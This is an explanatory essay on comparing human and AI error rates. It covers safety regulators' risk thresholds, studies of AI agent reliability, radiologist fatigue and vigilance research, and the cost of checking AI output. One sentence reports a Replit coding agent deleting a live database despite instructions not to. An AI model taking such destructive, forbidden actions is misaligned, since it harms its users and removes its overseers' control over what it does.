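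HSE puts the boundary between a broadly acceptable and a tolerable risk of death at 1 in a million per year. The boundary between tolerable and unacceptable is 1 in 1,000 per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE describes these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice, because the risks in most industries are much lower. In British construction, for example, about 1 in 21,000 workers died at work in 1999/2000.

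These limits are a poor guide to diagnosis because they apply to deaths that an activity causes, while screening prevents deaths, though not all of them. If one of the 10 patients whom the AI misses dies as a result, the risk for each person scanned is 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for the public. But the hospital didn't give anyone the disease, and without screening all 100 cases would go undetected.

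"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is more useful here. A British court interpreted the idea in a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. Under the resulting test, which HSE calls gross disproportion, an employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so a measure that costs slightly more than it is worth is still compulsory. HSE's since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, assumed that the disproportion should be larger for higher risks and mentioned a suggested maximum ratio of 10 to 1. At that ratio, a company running a very risky plant might have to spend £10 to prevent £1 of expected harm.

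The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable also covers AI that affects health and safety at work. An AI can be safer than the person it replaced and still fall short of this standard, for example if its owner refuses to make a cheap change that would halve its dangerous errors.

Aviation ties the allowed frequency of a failure to its severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives these approximate limits for airliner systems in FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

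| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress to passengers, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA also classes a failure as hazardous if it overloads the pilots so badly that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately. It treats the loss of human reliability in a combined system as a serious failure in itself, even before anyone gets hurt.

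No test flight programme could confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Engineers instead design aircraft so that several things must go wrong together to cause a catastrophe. The FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. It also wants manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures, faults that can go unnoticed, wherever practical. It is hard to get the same protection by installing the same AI twice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates would make the pair look far safer than it is.

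The EU's AI Act has a less exact test for high-risk systems, with no numbers like HSE's or the FAA's. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the risk remaining after a provider has taken its safety measures must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. Judging each hazard separately is sensible, since a low total could otherwise hide one bad risk. Lawmakers dropped a stricter draft that would have made providers reduce risks as far as possible. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable" using established principles such as ALARP. Until courts or standards bodies settle on an interpretation, two providers with the same error rates could reach opposite conclusions about whether their risk is acceptable. The Act separately requires human oversight of these systems.

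### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues used aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries as a model for testing AI agents. They argue that an average success rate doesn't show whether an agent behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it copes with changed conditions (robustness), whether it can tell when it is likely to fail (predictability), or how much harm its failures do (safety). They measured these four properties with twelve metrics.

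Consistency was measured by running each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the metric is designed to ignore accuracy. Other metrics compare the agent's steps, running time and spending across runs.

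Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. To test this, the researchers made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, changed the format of data, and reworded each instruction in five ways. For predictability, they asked each agent after a task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. For safety, another AI model checked records of the agents' work for broken rules and rated how serious each violation was.

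The study tested agents using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used a subset of 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. It left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

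Over the two years in which these models appeared, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Almost all the agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats, but some did much worse on GAIA when given reworded instructions with the same meaning.

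The overall reliability score doesn't include safety, which improved noticeably. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The finding that reliability has barely improved therefore applies mainly to consistency. For an operator worried about severe harm, the results are more encouraging than that finding suggests. However, the study used only two tests, one of them very small, and the strongest models of late 2026 came out too late to be included.

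How reliable an AI needs to be depends on its role. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone. This assumes that the person it assists will catch the failures.

### Are AI mistakes scattered and equally confident?

Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes lack the patterns that make human mistakes manageable. People tend to err at the edge of their knowledge, so one calculus mistake suggests that more will follow. They also err more when tired or distracted, and they often know when a question is beyond them. Schneier and Sanders write that language models' mistakes, by contrast, come at "seemingly random times" and do not cluster around particular topics, and that models state wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

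The models' mistakes are only partly scattered. In Rabanser's study, every model did worse on GAIA's harder tasks, so failures clustered where a person would expect them. But results also varied between runs, so even an operator who knows which tasks are difficult can find it hard to predict which attempt will fail.

Random errors and consistent errors call for different remedies. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in different words and combining the answers, though a person would find being questioned this way too annoying. If a model is wrong 20 percent of the time, at random, a majority vote of five independent answers would be wrong only about 6 percent of the time. If the model instead always fails on the same 20 percent of questions, voting doesn't help, but the operator can learn which questions those are and give them to someone else. Neither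 remedy helps much once an agent has acted. Rabanser and colleagues mention, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

Discrimination measures whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. It is how often a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Calibration doesn't measure this. A model that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it is equally confident when right and when wrong.

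Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated and Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident, which is the opposite of what Schneier and Sanders describe. But on τ-bench, all the models were severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed a modest improvement.

Discrimination was also better on GAIA, where most models could raise their accuracy at least modestly by skipping the tasks they were least confident about. On τ-bench, skipping those tasks worked no better than skipping tasks at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

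By mid-2026, "equally confident" no longer held as a general rule, but it still described most models on the customer-service tasks. An operator can't assume that a model's confidence will be informative on one kind of work because it is informative on another. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so differences between individual models there could be partly luck.

Schneier and Sanders, writing in January 2025, before most of these models existed, acknowledged that some AI mistakes resemble human ones. They note that small changes in wording also affect people's answers to opinion polls, and that some language models, perhaps like people, lose track of the middle of a long document.

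### Conditions that change AI error

An error rate describes a system working under particular conditions. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is meaningful only if it includes a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will operate, and evidence from those conditions. That evidence is no longer valid when the model, its documents or its tools change.

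A change in the inputs can raise an AI's error rate even when the software stays the same. At the imaginary hospital, the AI makes 302 errors on the 2,000 scans from the old machine and 98 on the other 8,000. If a newer machine breaks down and the old one has to produce 4,000 of the 10,000 scans, the AI will make about 678 errors instead of 400, raising its error rate from 4.0 to 6.8 percent. The human reader, who does equally well on both kinds of scan, will still make 220 errors.

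A change in the patients can change which reader is preferable, even if the images are just as clear. Suppose the hospital starts scanning people who already have symptoms, and 5 percent of them have the disease instead of 1 percent. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, then for every 10,000 patients the human will miss 100 cases and the AI 50, while the AI will raise about 182 more false alarms. The AI is now the better choice if a missed case is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm, down from 19 times. A hospital that prefers the human reader for screening could therefore reasonably prefer the AI for patients with symptoms.

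The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change, which engineers call concept drift. A model that learned to spot fraud from last year's cases will miss a new kind of fraud even if the transactions look much the same.

Systems that look things up can fail in additional ways. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component has obviously failed. They recommend documenting every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects.

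A faulty test can also make an error rate appear to change. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the τ-bench tasks with errors, the agents' calibration improved. On the faulty tasks, an agent could answer correctly and confidently but be marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

Human error also changes with conditions, especially fatigue and workload. These don't affect software in the same way, so an AI doesn't get worse during a night shift. But a radiologist who sees a run of blurry images can ask why, while an AI may keep scoring them unless somebody has built a check for unusual inputs.

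### Rare catastrophes and unequal harm

Expected cost can in principle include rare catastrophes, though critics can object that it hides them because it is an average. Suppose a faulty update to the AI could destroy the hospital's archive of scans, which would be as bad as 500,000 false alarms. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 for each batch of 10,000 scans, it adds 50 to the AI's expected cost. With a cost ratio of 50, the AI's total rises from 890 to 940, still well below the human's 1,200. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it adds 500, and the AI becomes the worse choice.

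The hospital can't tell which chance is the real one, because either would be quite plausible even after 100 batches without an accident. The choice of reader would depend on a number nobody knows. This is a good reason to deal with catastrophes separately, for example by keeping a backup of the archive that the AI can't alter. The FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures likewise doesn't depend on anyone estimating a tiny probability correctly. Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall score, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for an agent that causes catastrophic harm 1 percent of the time.

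It is less clear whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out. HSE considers it intolerable for a major industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people or more. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years averages one per century, so HSE is clearly considering more than the average. Yet in its withdrawn guidance on chemical sites, HSE preferred to use the expected number of deaths, because researchers had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents. For the hospital, a cluster of misses could even be easier to correct. If the AI suddenly stopped flagging anything, someone would probably notice and recall the patients, whereas ten misses scattered through every batch would attract no attention.

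The other objection is that a total ignores how harm is distributed. Suppose that 20 of the 100 diseased scans come from the old machine, that the human reader misses 4 of those, and that all 10 of the AI's misses are among them:

| Misses | Human reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 diseased scans from the old machine | 4 | 10 |
| 80 diseased scans from newer machines | 16 | 0 |
| All 100 diseased scans | 20 | 10 |

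The AI halves the total number of misses, but it misses the disease in half of the affected patients scanned on the old machine. If that machine is in the poorest part of the city, switching to the AI would help most patients but harm those who probably have the fewest other chances of a diagnosis.

This objection is correct, and safety regulators already allow for it. HSE limits the risk that any individual has to bear, and compares costs and benefits below that limit. It also looks beyond average risk. In the late 1990s, a member of the British public had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance per year of dying from the use of gas, which was low enough to be broadly acceptable. HSE still acted, because landlords who skipped cheap safety checks were putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

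HSE warns that limits on individual risk can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend far too much on them. At the hospital, though, protecting the worst-off patients also happens to reduce the total harm. If one miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, giving the AI every scan does as much harm as 890 false alarms. If the human reads the scans from the old machine and the AI reads the rest, there are 4 misses and 138 false alarms, which reduces the total to 338.

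## How fatigue, workload and rare events change human error

The hospital's human reader misses 20 of the 100 diseased scans, but that figure is an average over good and bad hours. Suppose the reader does half of the scans while fresh and half while tired, and that each half includes 50 diseased scans:

| Misses | Human reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diseased scans, reader fresh | 4 | 5 |
| 50 diseased scans, reader tired | 16 | 5 |
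| All 100 diseased scans | 20 | 10 |

If the hospital gives the AI only the half that the human would read while tired, there will be 4 + 5 = 9 misses, compared with 20 for the human alone and 10 for the AI alone. If each reader's false alarms divide evenly between the halves, there will also be 100 + 195 = 295 false alarms. When each miss counts as 50 false alarms, the total is 9 × 50 + 295 = 745, compared with 890 for the AI alone and 1,200 for the human alone. If the hospital could find a second rested reader to take that half instead, the results would be better still, with 8 misses and 200 false alarms in total.

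The plan only works if the reader gets much worse when tired and the hospital knows when that happens. Most measured fatigue effects are smaller than this invented fourfold increase. "Tired" is also too vague to plan around. A radiologist at four in the morning may be short of sleep, may have been looking at images for hours without a break, and may have too many patients waiting. The disease is also rare, so even a reader who has slept well is more likely to miss it.

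### Sleep loss and long shifts

Aquino, Shah and Kaplan (2025), in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, describe a small experiment in which twelve radiologists looked for fractures in 20 X-rays at the end of a nine-hour day shift and again at the end of a nine-hour night shift. After the night shift they took 36 seconds per case instead of 25, and their eyes took longer to settle on a fracture. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, report that the radiologists' accuracy was also lower after the night shift, at 0.806 compared with 0.926 after the day shift, where 1 is perfect. The radiologists were therefore not trading accuracy for speed.

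An ordinary working day seems to reduce accuracy less. Krupinski and colleagues tested 40 readers on 60 possible fractures before and after a day in the clinic, and their accuracy score fell from 0.885 to 0.852. On a lung nodule task, trainees' scores fell from 79 to 75 percent, but experienced radiologists did not get worse. In another study, radiologists who had just worked eight hours found major fractures as well as rested ones did.

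Records of real work also show more errors late in long shifts. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations found more major discrepancies on longer shifts and on busier ones. Errors occurred about nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. In a smaller study, which Taylor-Phillips and Stinton also review, ten trainees worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies appeared in 2 percent of their reports from the last two hours and 1 percent of their earlier ones.

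Error rates often differ little between day and night. For X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT scans, Aquino and colleagues cite major discrepancy rates of 0.13 percent by day and 0.14 percent overnight. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to one more error in 10,000 examinations. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15 percent by day to 0.20 percent in the evening and 0.23 percent overnight, which is eight more errors in 10,000 overnight than by day. A hospital with too few rested readers would therefore gain more by assigning them to the second group of scans.

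### Nights without more errors

Some researchers have found no increase in errors at night. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, examined 8,338 emergency reports that 14 junior radiologists wrote at a Shanghai hospital. Senior radiologists made corrections that could affect the patient's care in 25.1 percent of daytime reports and 21.9 percent of night-time reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

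| Period | Reports per hour | Reports corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 am to 11 am | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| 11 am to 4 pm | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| 8 pm to 2 am | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| 2 am to 8 am | 10.3 | 19.0% |

A lighter workload could explain why the small hours had the fewest corrections. The radiologists had about six minutes for each report after 2 am, compared with two minutes earlier in the night. The extra time may have offset impairment from working so late. If so, a hospital that sent them more scans during those hours would probably see more errors.

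Workload can't explain all the differences in the table. The first halves of the day and night shifts were equally busy, yet the seniors corrected fewer reports at night. Rest may partly explain this, because everyone had at least 24 hours off before a night shift but no special rest before a day shift. The seniors also worked nights, and tired seniors may miss more mistakes, which would make the juniors look more accurate than they were.

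A study of pediatric radiologists is harder to reconcile with the workload explanation. Sammer and colleagues counted how often peers found something to learn from in a radiologist's report, which is a rough guide to errors. According to Aquino and colleagues, the rate was highest between 5 pm and 10 pm and lowest between 10 pm and 7 am, although the overnight radiologists read the most examinations per hour. One possible reason is that people who choose regular night work tolerate it better than average. Aquino and colleagues note that "evening types" report adapting to such shifts more easily, and some hospitals have teams who work mostly or only at night.

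A hospital therefore can't use the clock alone to decide when its readers are unreliable. It would have to measure its own error rates by shift, hour and workload.

### Shorter shifts and more patients

Hospitals can't avoid night work, but they can shorten shifts. The ROSTERS trial tested whether this would reduce errors by residents (doctors in specialist training), who in the United States often work 24 hours or more at a time. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports the main results. *Extended Work Shifts and Neurobehavioral Performance in Resident-Physicians* (Rahman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2021) describes the schedules more fully and reports tests of the doctors' alertness.

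Six children's intensive care units each used both schedules, in random order. Each unit had four months to settle into a schedule before eight months of data collection. On the traditional schedule, every third or fourth shift lasted 24 to 28 hours. The new schedule limited most shifts to 16 hours. To find errors, the researchers watched the residents at work, reviewed all their patients' charts, and collected reports from staff. Two physicians who didn't know which schedule was in use then judged each suspected error.

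| | Shifts of 24 hours or more | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors by residents, per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors in the whole unit, per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Lapses of attention in a 10-minute test | 6.8 | 2.9 |

Doctors on the shorter shifts made serious errors more often, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They did so despite being more alert, with fewer than half as many lapses in a reaction-time test. The estimated relative risk of serious errors was 1.53, which is higher than the ratio of the two raw rates. Results varied a lot between hospitals, with errors rising in three units, staying about the same in two and falling in one.

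The most likely explanation is that each doctor had more patients. If doctors work fewer hours and the hospital hires nobody else, fewer of them are on duty at any time. Rahman and colleagues found that serious errors increased with the number of patients per doctor. When they adjusted for this, the rate of serious errors on the new schedule was 0.48 times the rate on the old one (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.77). On this estimate, shorter shifts would have roughly halved serious errors if the workload had stayed the same.

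The estimate of 0.48 is less certain than the trial's main result. The researchers assigned schedules at random but not workloads, so busier units may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients. The original analysis also adjusted for patients per doctor and found only that the increase in errors disappeared. It is therefore fairly clear that the extra patients cancelled any benefit from better-rested doctors, but less clear how large that benefit was.

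In two earlier large US trials, FIRST and iCOMPARE, limiting first-year residents to 16-hour shifts also did not reduce complications or deaths among surgical patients, or deaths among medical patients. In 2017, the body that accredits US residency programmes again allowed first-year residents to work shifts of 24 to 28 hours.

Fatigue also builds up from week to week. By the fourth week of the traditional schedule, the ROSTERS doctors did worse on the attention test at the start of a shift than they had at the end of one in the first week. The invented hospital's split between a fresh half and a tired half would fail with readers like these, because they would start the "fresh" half already tired.

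### Time on task

People can also lose concentration when they are well rested. During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed more of them as their patrols went on, so the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

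People watching for signals detect fewer of them as time passes, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Many have replicated it since Mackworth published his experiments in 1948. In most tasks, the decline ends after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. Some experiments with complicated displays found little or no decline over several hours, though the watchers missed many signals throughout. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or prevent the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

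Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong. A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or may have raised the threshold for reporting one. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is:

*d′* = *z*(share of signals reported) − *z*(share of non-signals reported)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher threshold lowers both shares but should leave *d′* unchanged, whereas a loss of ability reduces *d′*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions in which *d′* or a similar measure usually fell, suggesting that ability really declines.

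People in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall any further. If a watcher's detections drop from 90 to 80 percent while false alarms stay at 1 percent, measured sensitivity (*d′*) falls from about 3.6 to 3.2, even if the watcher has only become more cautious. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to watch for words naming four-legged animals. Some participants also saw the names of other animals, which led them to raise more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to these two kinds of animal, the watchers had become more cautious but no worse at telling them apart.

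A watcher's mind may also wander for a while, so that they respond to neither signals nor non-signals. One reanalysis of a large study changed the explanation from a loss of ability to these lapses. Klein and Feltmate conclude that several causes operate together, in proportions that depend on the task. The remedy depends on the cause. A break may help someone whose mind is wandering, while someone who has become too cautious may need feedback about missed signals.

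The laboratory findings have not fully carried over to radiology. Taylor-Phillips led CO-OPS, a trial of more than a million women in the English breast screening programme, where two people read each mammogram in batches of about 35. In half of the pairs, both readers read the batch in the same order. In the others, one reader started from the end, so that the two wouldn't both be at their least attentive on the same images. If attention faded during a batch, the second arrangement should have found more cancers, but the detection rates were nearly identical. Readers also called back fewer women as a batch went on, apparently because they raised fewer false alarms.

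This is much better evidence about mammography than any experiment with a dial. But it applies to trained readers working through short batches, and it doesn't rule out a decline over a whole day.

The best-known claim that judgment declines over a session comes from law. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso studied 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The judges granted about 65 percent of parole requests at the start of a session, almost none at the end, and about 65 percent again after a meal break. Many readers concluded that hunger made the judges deny more requests.

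Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come just before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for this. Andreas Glöckner then used simulations to show that, because favourable rulings take longer, judges would produce much of the pattern by not starting long cases shortly before a break. The study is weak support for any claim about human error, both because of these objections and because nobody knows which rulings were correct. Even a real fall in approvals wouldn't show that the judges made more mistakes.

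### Rare targets

At the hospital, 99 of every 100 scans are healthy, which makes the remaining one easier to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this effect, called the prevalence effect, in 2005 with volunteers who searched images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Unlike the vigilance decrement, the prevalence effect appears even when people can look at each image for as long as they like.

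Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether the effect also occurs among experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Even with these additions, only about 1 percent of the women whose images they read had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

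The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real. A lower threshold alone doesn't seem to explain it either. By the formula for *d′*, lowering the threshold enough to cut misses from 30 to 12 percent would have raised false alarms from the clinic's 20 percent of healthy cases to about 42 percent. They rose only to 27 percent in the laboratory, and even that increase could be due to chance. The radiologists may also have searched more thoroughly when they expected to find something, or the quiet of the laboratory may have helped.

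Other researchers have found the effect in airport baggage screeners and in drivers looking for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. It doesn't appear in every task. In an experiment reported in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, people missed rare abnormalities no more often than common ones, perhaps because the images were easy and few people made mistakes.

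The prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried making people search in pairs, forcing them to respond more slowly, and adding a second, more common target, among other things. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only thing that helped was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. People then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. That could still be a good trade for the imaginary hospital, which may accept 50 false alarms to avoid one miss.

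### Tired people working with AI

An AI can make disease more or less rare in the scans people read. If the hospital's reader looked only at the scans the AI flags, 19 percent of them would show disease. The prevalence effect should be much weaker, but nobody would look for the 10 cases the AI missed. If the reader instead checked the 9,520 scans the AI clears, only about one in 950 would show disease. The reader would probably miss more of those 10 cases than if they were mixed in with all the scans, even without automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when the evidence shows it is wrong. A better AI that missed only 2 cases would make this job harder, because the reader would have to find them among about 9,500 scans.

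People who supervise a machine have to watch for long periods for problems that rarely occur. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites Thomas Sheridan's 1970 description of the operator's shift from controlling a system to supervising it, and notes that people still have to detect malfunctions and unusual events. An employer can give supervisors breaks or pay them to stay vigilant, but both make the AI more expensive to use.

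Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest that if an AI removes the easy normal scans, radiologists will spend all day on difficult ones. This could tire them more, but it could also help them find disease, because a larger share of the remaining scans would contain it. They also suggest that an AI that marks suspicious regions could interrupt radiologists with false prompts and lead them to raise more false alarms, as older software did in breast screening. These are predictions from earlier research on fatigue, and the net effect could differ between hospitals.

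Fatigue may also make people less likely to consult an AI. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models. Researchers followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but the odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28 percent with each hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 50 percent chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 21 percent chance four hours later.

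Yesil blames fatigue, but hours on shift are only a rough measure of it. Doctors may also have had more patients later in their shifts, or less reason to consult the tool about patients they had already assessed. Use also fell from 68 to 30 percent over the four weeks, which could reflect fading novelty more than tiredness. The doctors were still selective, and the odds that they used the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units.

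Whatever the cause, doctors may not open an optional tool late in a shift, when they are more likely to need it. The imaginary hospital's plan has the same weakness if a tired reader has to decide when to hand the scans over. The hospital could avoid relying on that decision by using its own error records to set a fixed hour for the handover.

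## What it costs to check an AI's work

Checking an AI's work uses up some of the time that the AI saved. Verification cost is the time, money or attention spent checking an output before relying on it. Checking may take much less than doing the task, or nearly as much. Confirming that a finished sudoku follows the rules takes a minute, even if solving it took an hour, but an auditor who doubts a company's accounts may have to go back through the receipts. Verification cost does not include repairing an error, which is needed only when a check finds one.

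### When a check pays

A check is worth making when:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss if the error gets through > cost of the check

If a caught error takes time to repair, the repair cost comes off the loss.

Take an invented task that a person does in 60 minutes, with a 3 percent chance of a serious error. An AI does it in 1 minute, with a 5 percent chance. The person can give the AI's work a light check, which takes 10 minutes and catches half of the errors, or a deep check, which takes 45 minutes and catches 95 percent. After catching an error, the person redoes the task correctly in 60 minutes. The loss from an uncaught error can also be expressed in minutes, so that everything adds up. With a light check and a loss of 2,000 minutes, the expected total is:

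1 + 10 + (0.05 × 0.5 × 60) + (0.05 × 0.5 × 2,000) = 62.5 minutes

| Loss from an uncaught error | Person does the task | AI, no check | AI, light check | AI, deep check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 66 | 11 | 17.5 | 49.35 | No check |
| 1,000 | 90 | 51 | 37.5 | 51.35 | Light check |
| 2,000 | 120 | 101 | 62.5 | 53.85 | Deep check |
| 20,000 | 660 | 1,001 | 512.5 | 98.85 | Deep check |

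When an error loses little time, using the AI's answer unchecked is the best option. A light check becomes the best option when an error loses about 460 minutes, and a deep check does at about 1,616. At 20,000 minutes, using the AI without checking is the worst option, worse even than having no AI. Doing the task by hand is never the best option in this example, because the AI with a deep check takes less time on average and leaves errors in 0.25 percent of tasks, compared with 3 percent by hand.

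A better AI can lead to more errors in finished work. Suppose its error rate falls from 5 to 1 percent and an uncaught error still loses 2,000 minutes. Not checking now has the lowest total, at 21 minutes, slightly below the light check at 21.3. The person is better off, because the lowest total used to be 53.85 minutes. But the share of tasks that go out with an error has risen from 0.25 to 1 percent, because the AI's improvement reduced errors by a smaller proportion than the check had.

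### Workers and employers want different amounts of checking

The person who would check an AI's work often bears only part of the loss from an error. Suppose people lose 20,000 minutes in total to an uncaught error, but the worker loses only 200 of those. The worker will use the AI without checking, because that takes an average of 11 minutes of their own time per task, including time lost to errors, and every other option takes more. The average total for everyone affected is then 1,001 minutes per task, up from 660 before the AI arrived.

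Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a general model of this choice. A worker decides how often to delegate a task to an AI and how much effort, *s*, to put into checking the result. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task and in how reliably they find errors. A delegated task succeeds with probability:

*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × *φ*(*s*) × *p*ᵥᵥ

Here *p*ₐ is the chance that the AI gets the task right, *p*ᵥᵥ is the chance that the worker would, and *φ*(*s*) is the chance that the worker's effort will reveal an AI error. The task is done correctly if the AI gets it right, or if the worker notices the AI's error and then does the task correctly. Workers find more errors when they put in more effort, but with diminishing returns.

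For a given amount of checking, each delegated task brings the worker the same gain or loss. If delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. Workers therefore do everything by hand, delegate everything and check it, or delegate everything without checking. A tiny change in the AI or in the worker's skill can move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything.

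In one of the model's numerical examples, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, and success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. A worker who delegates without checking therefore loses 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units in expected success. A poor checker will do the task by hand if the effort of doing so is worth slightly less than 1.4 units to them, and will hand all of it to the AI if the effort is worth slightly more. The employer values success at 26 units and bears 30 percent of the cost of the worker's effort, so it loses about 2.2 units per task when the worker switches to the AI.

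Huang and colleagues suggest that such jumps could explain why accountability sometimes fails suddenly. The move from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual because checking effort can start near zero. Adding a cost that rises faster and faster with the amount delegated also smooths the jump, but workers who check badly still delegate too much.

Two of the model's results are awkward for employers. Training people to check can backfire if it improves their checking enough to make delegation attractive but not enough to make it safe. Weak checkers may also stop doing the work themselves when the AI becomes more capable. The model produces both results without assuming that people are lazy or trust the AI too much.

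The model has barely been applied to data. Huang and colleagues used one clinician's readings of chest X-rays to show how to fit the model, not to test it. The clinician alone got all 14 possible findings right in 17 of 38 cases, and the AI alone did so in 14 cases. With the AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The two-case difference between the clinician's results with and without the AI could easily be luck. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors.

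### The price of vigilance

An employer could try to solve the problem by paying a bonus for correct work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that the bonus gets more expensive as the AI improves, an effect they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

In the invented task, for example, when the AI's error rate is 5 percent, a light check raises the chance of a correct result by 2.5 percentage points. The check takes the worker 10 minutes, plus an average of 1.5 minutes to correct the errors it finds. To make the check worthwhile for the worker, the bonus for a correct result must therefore be worth at least 11.5 ÷ 0.025 = 460 minutes of pay.

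| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes a light check worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | 460 minutes of pay |
| 1% | 2,060 minutes of pay |
| 0.1% | 20,060 minutes of pay |

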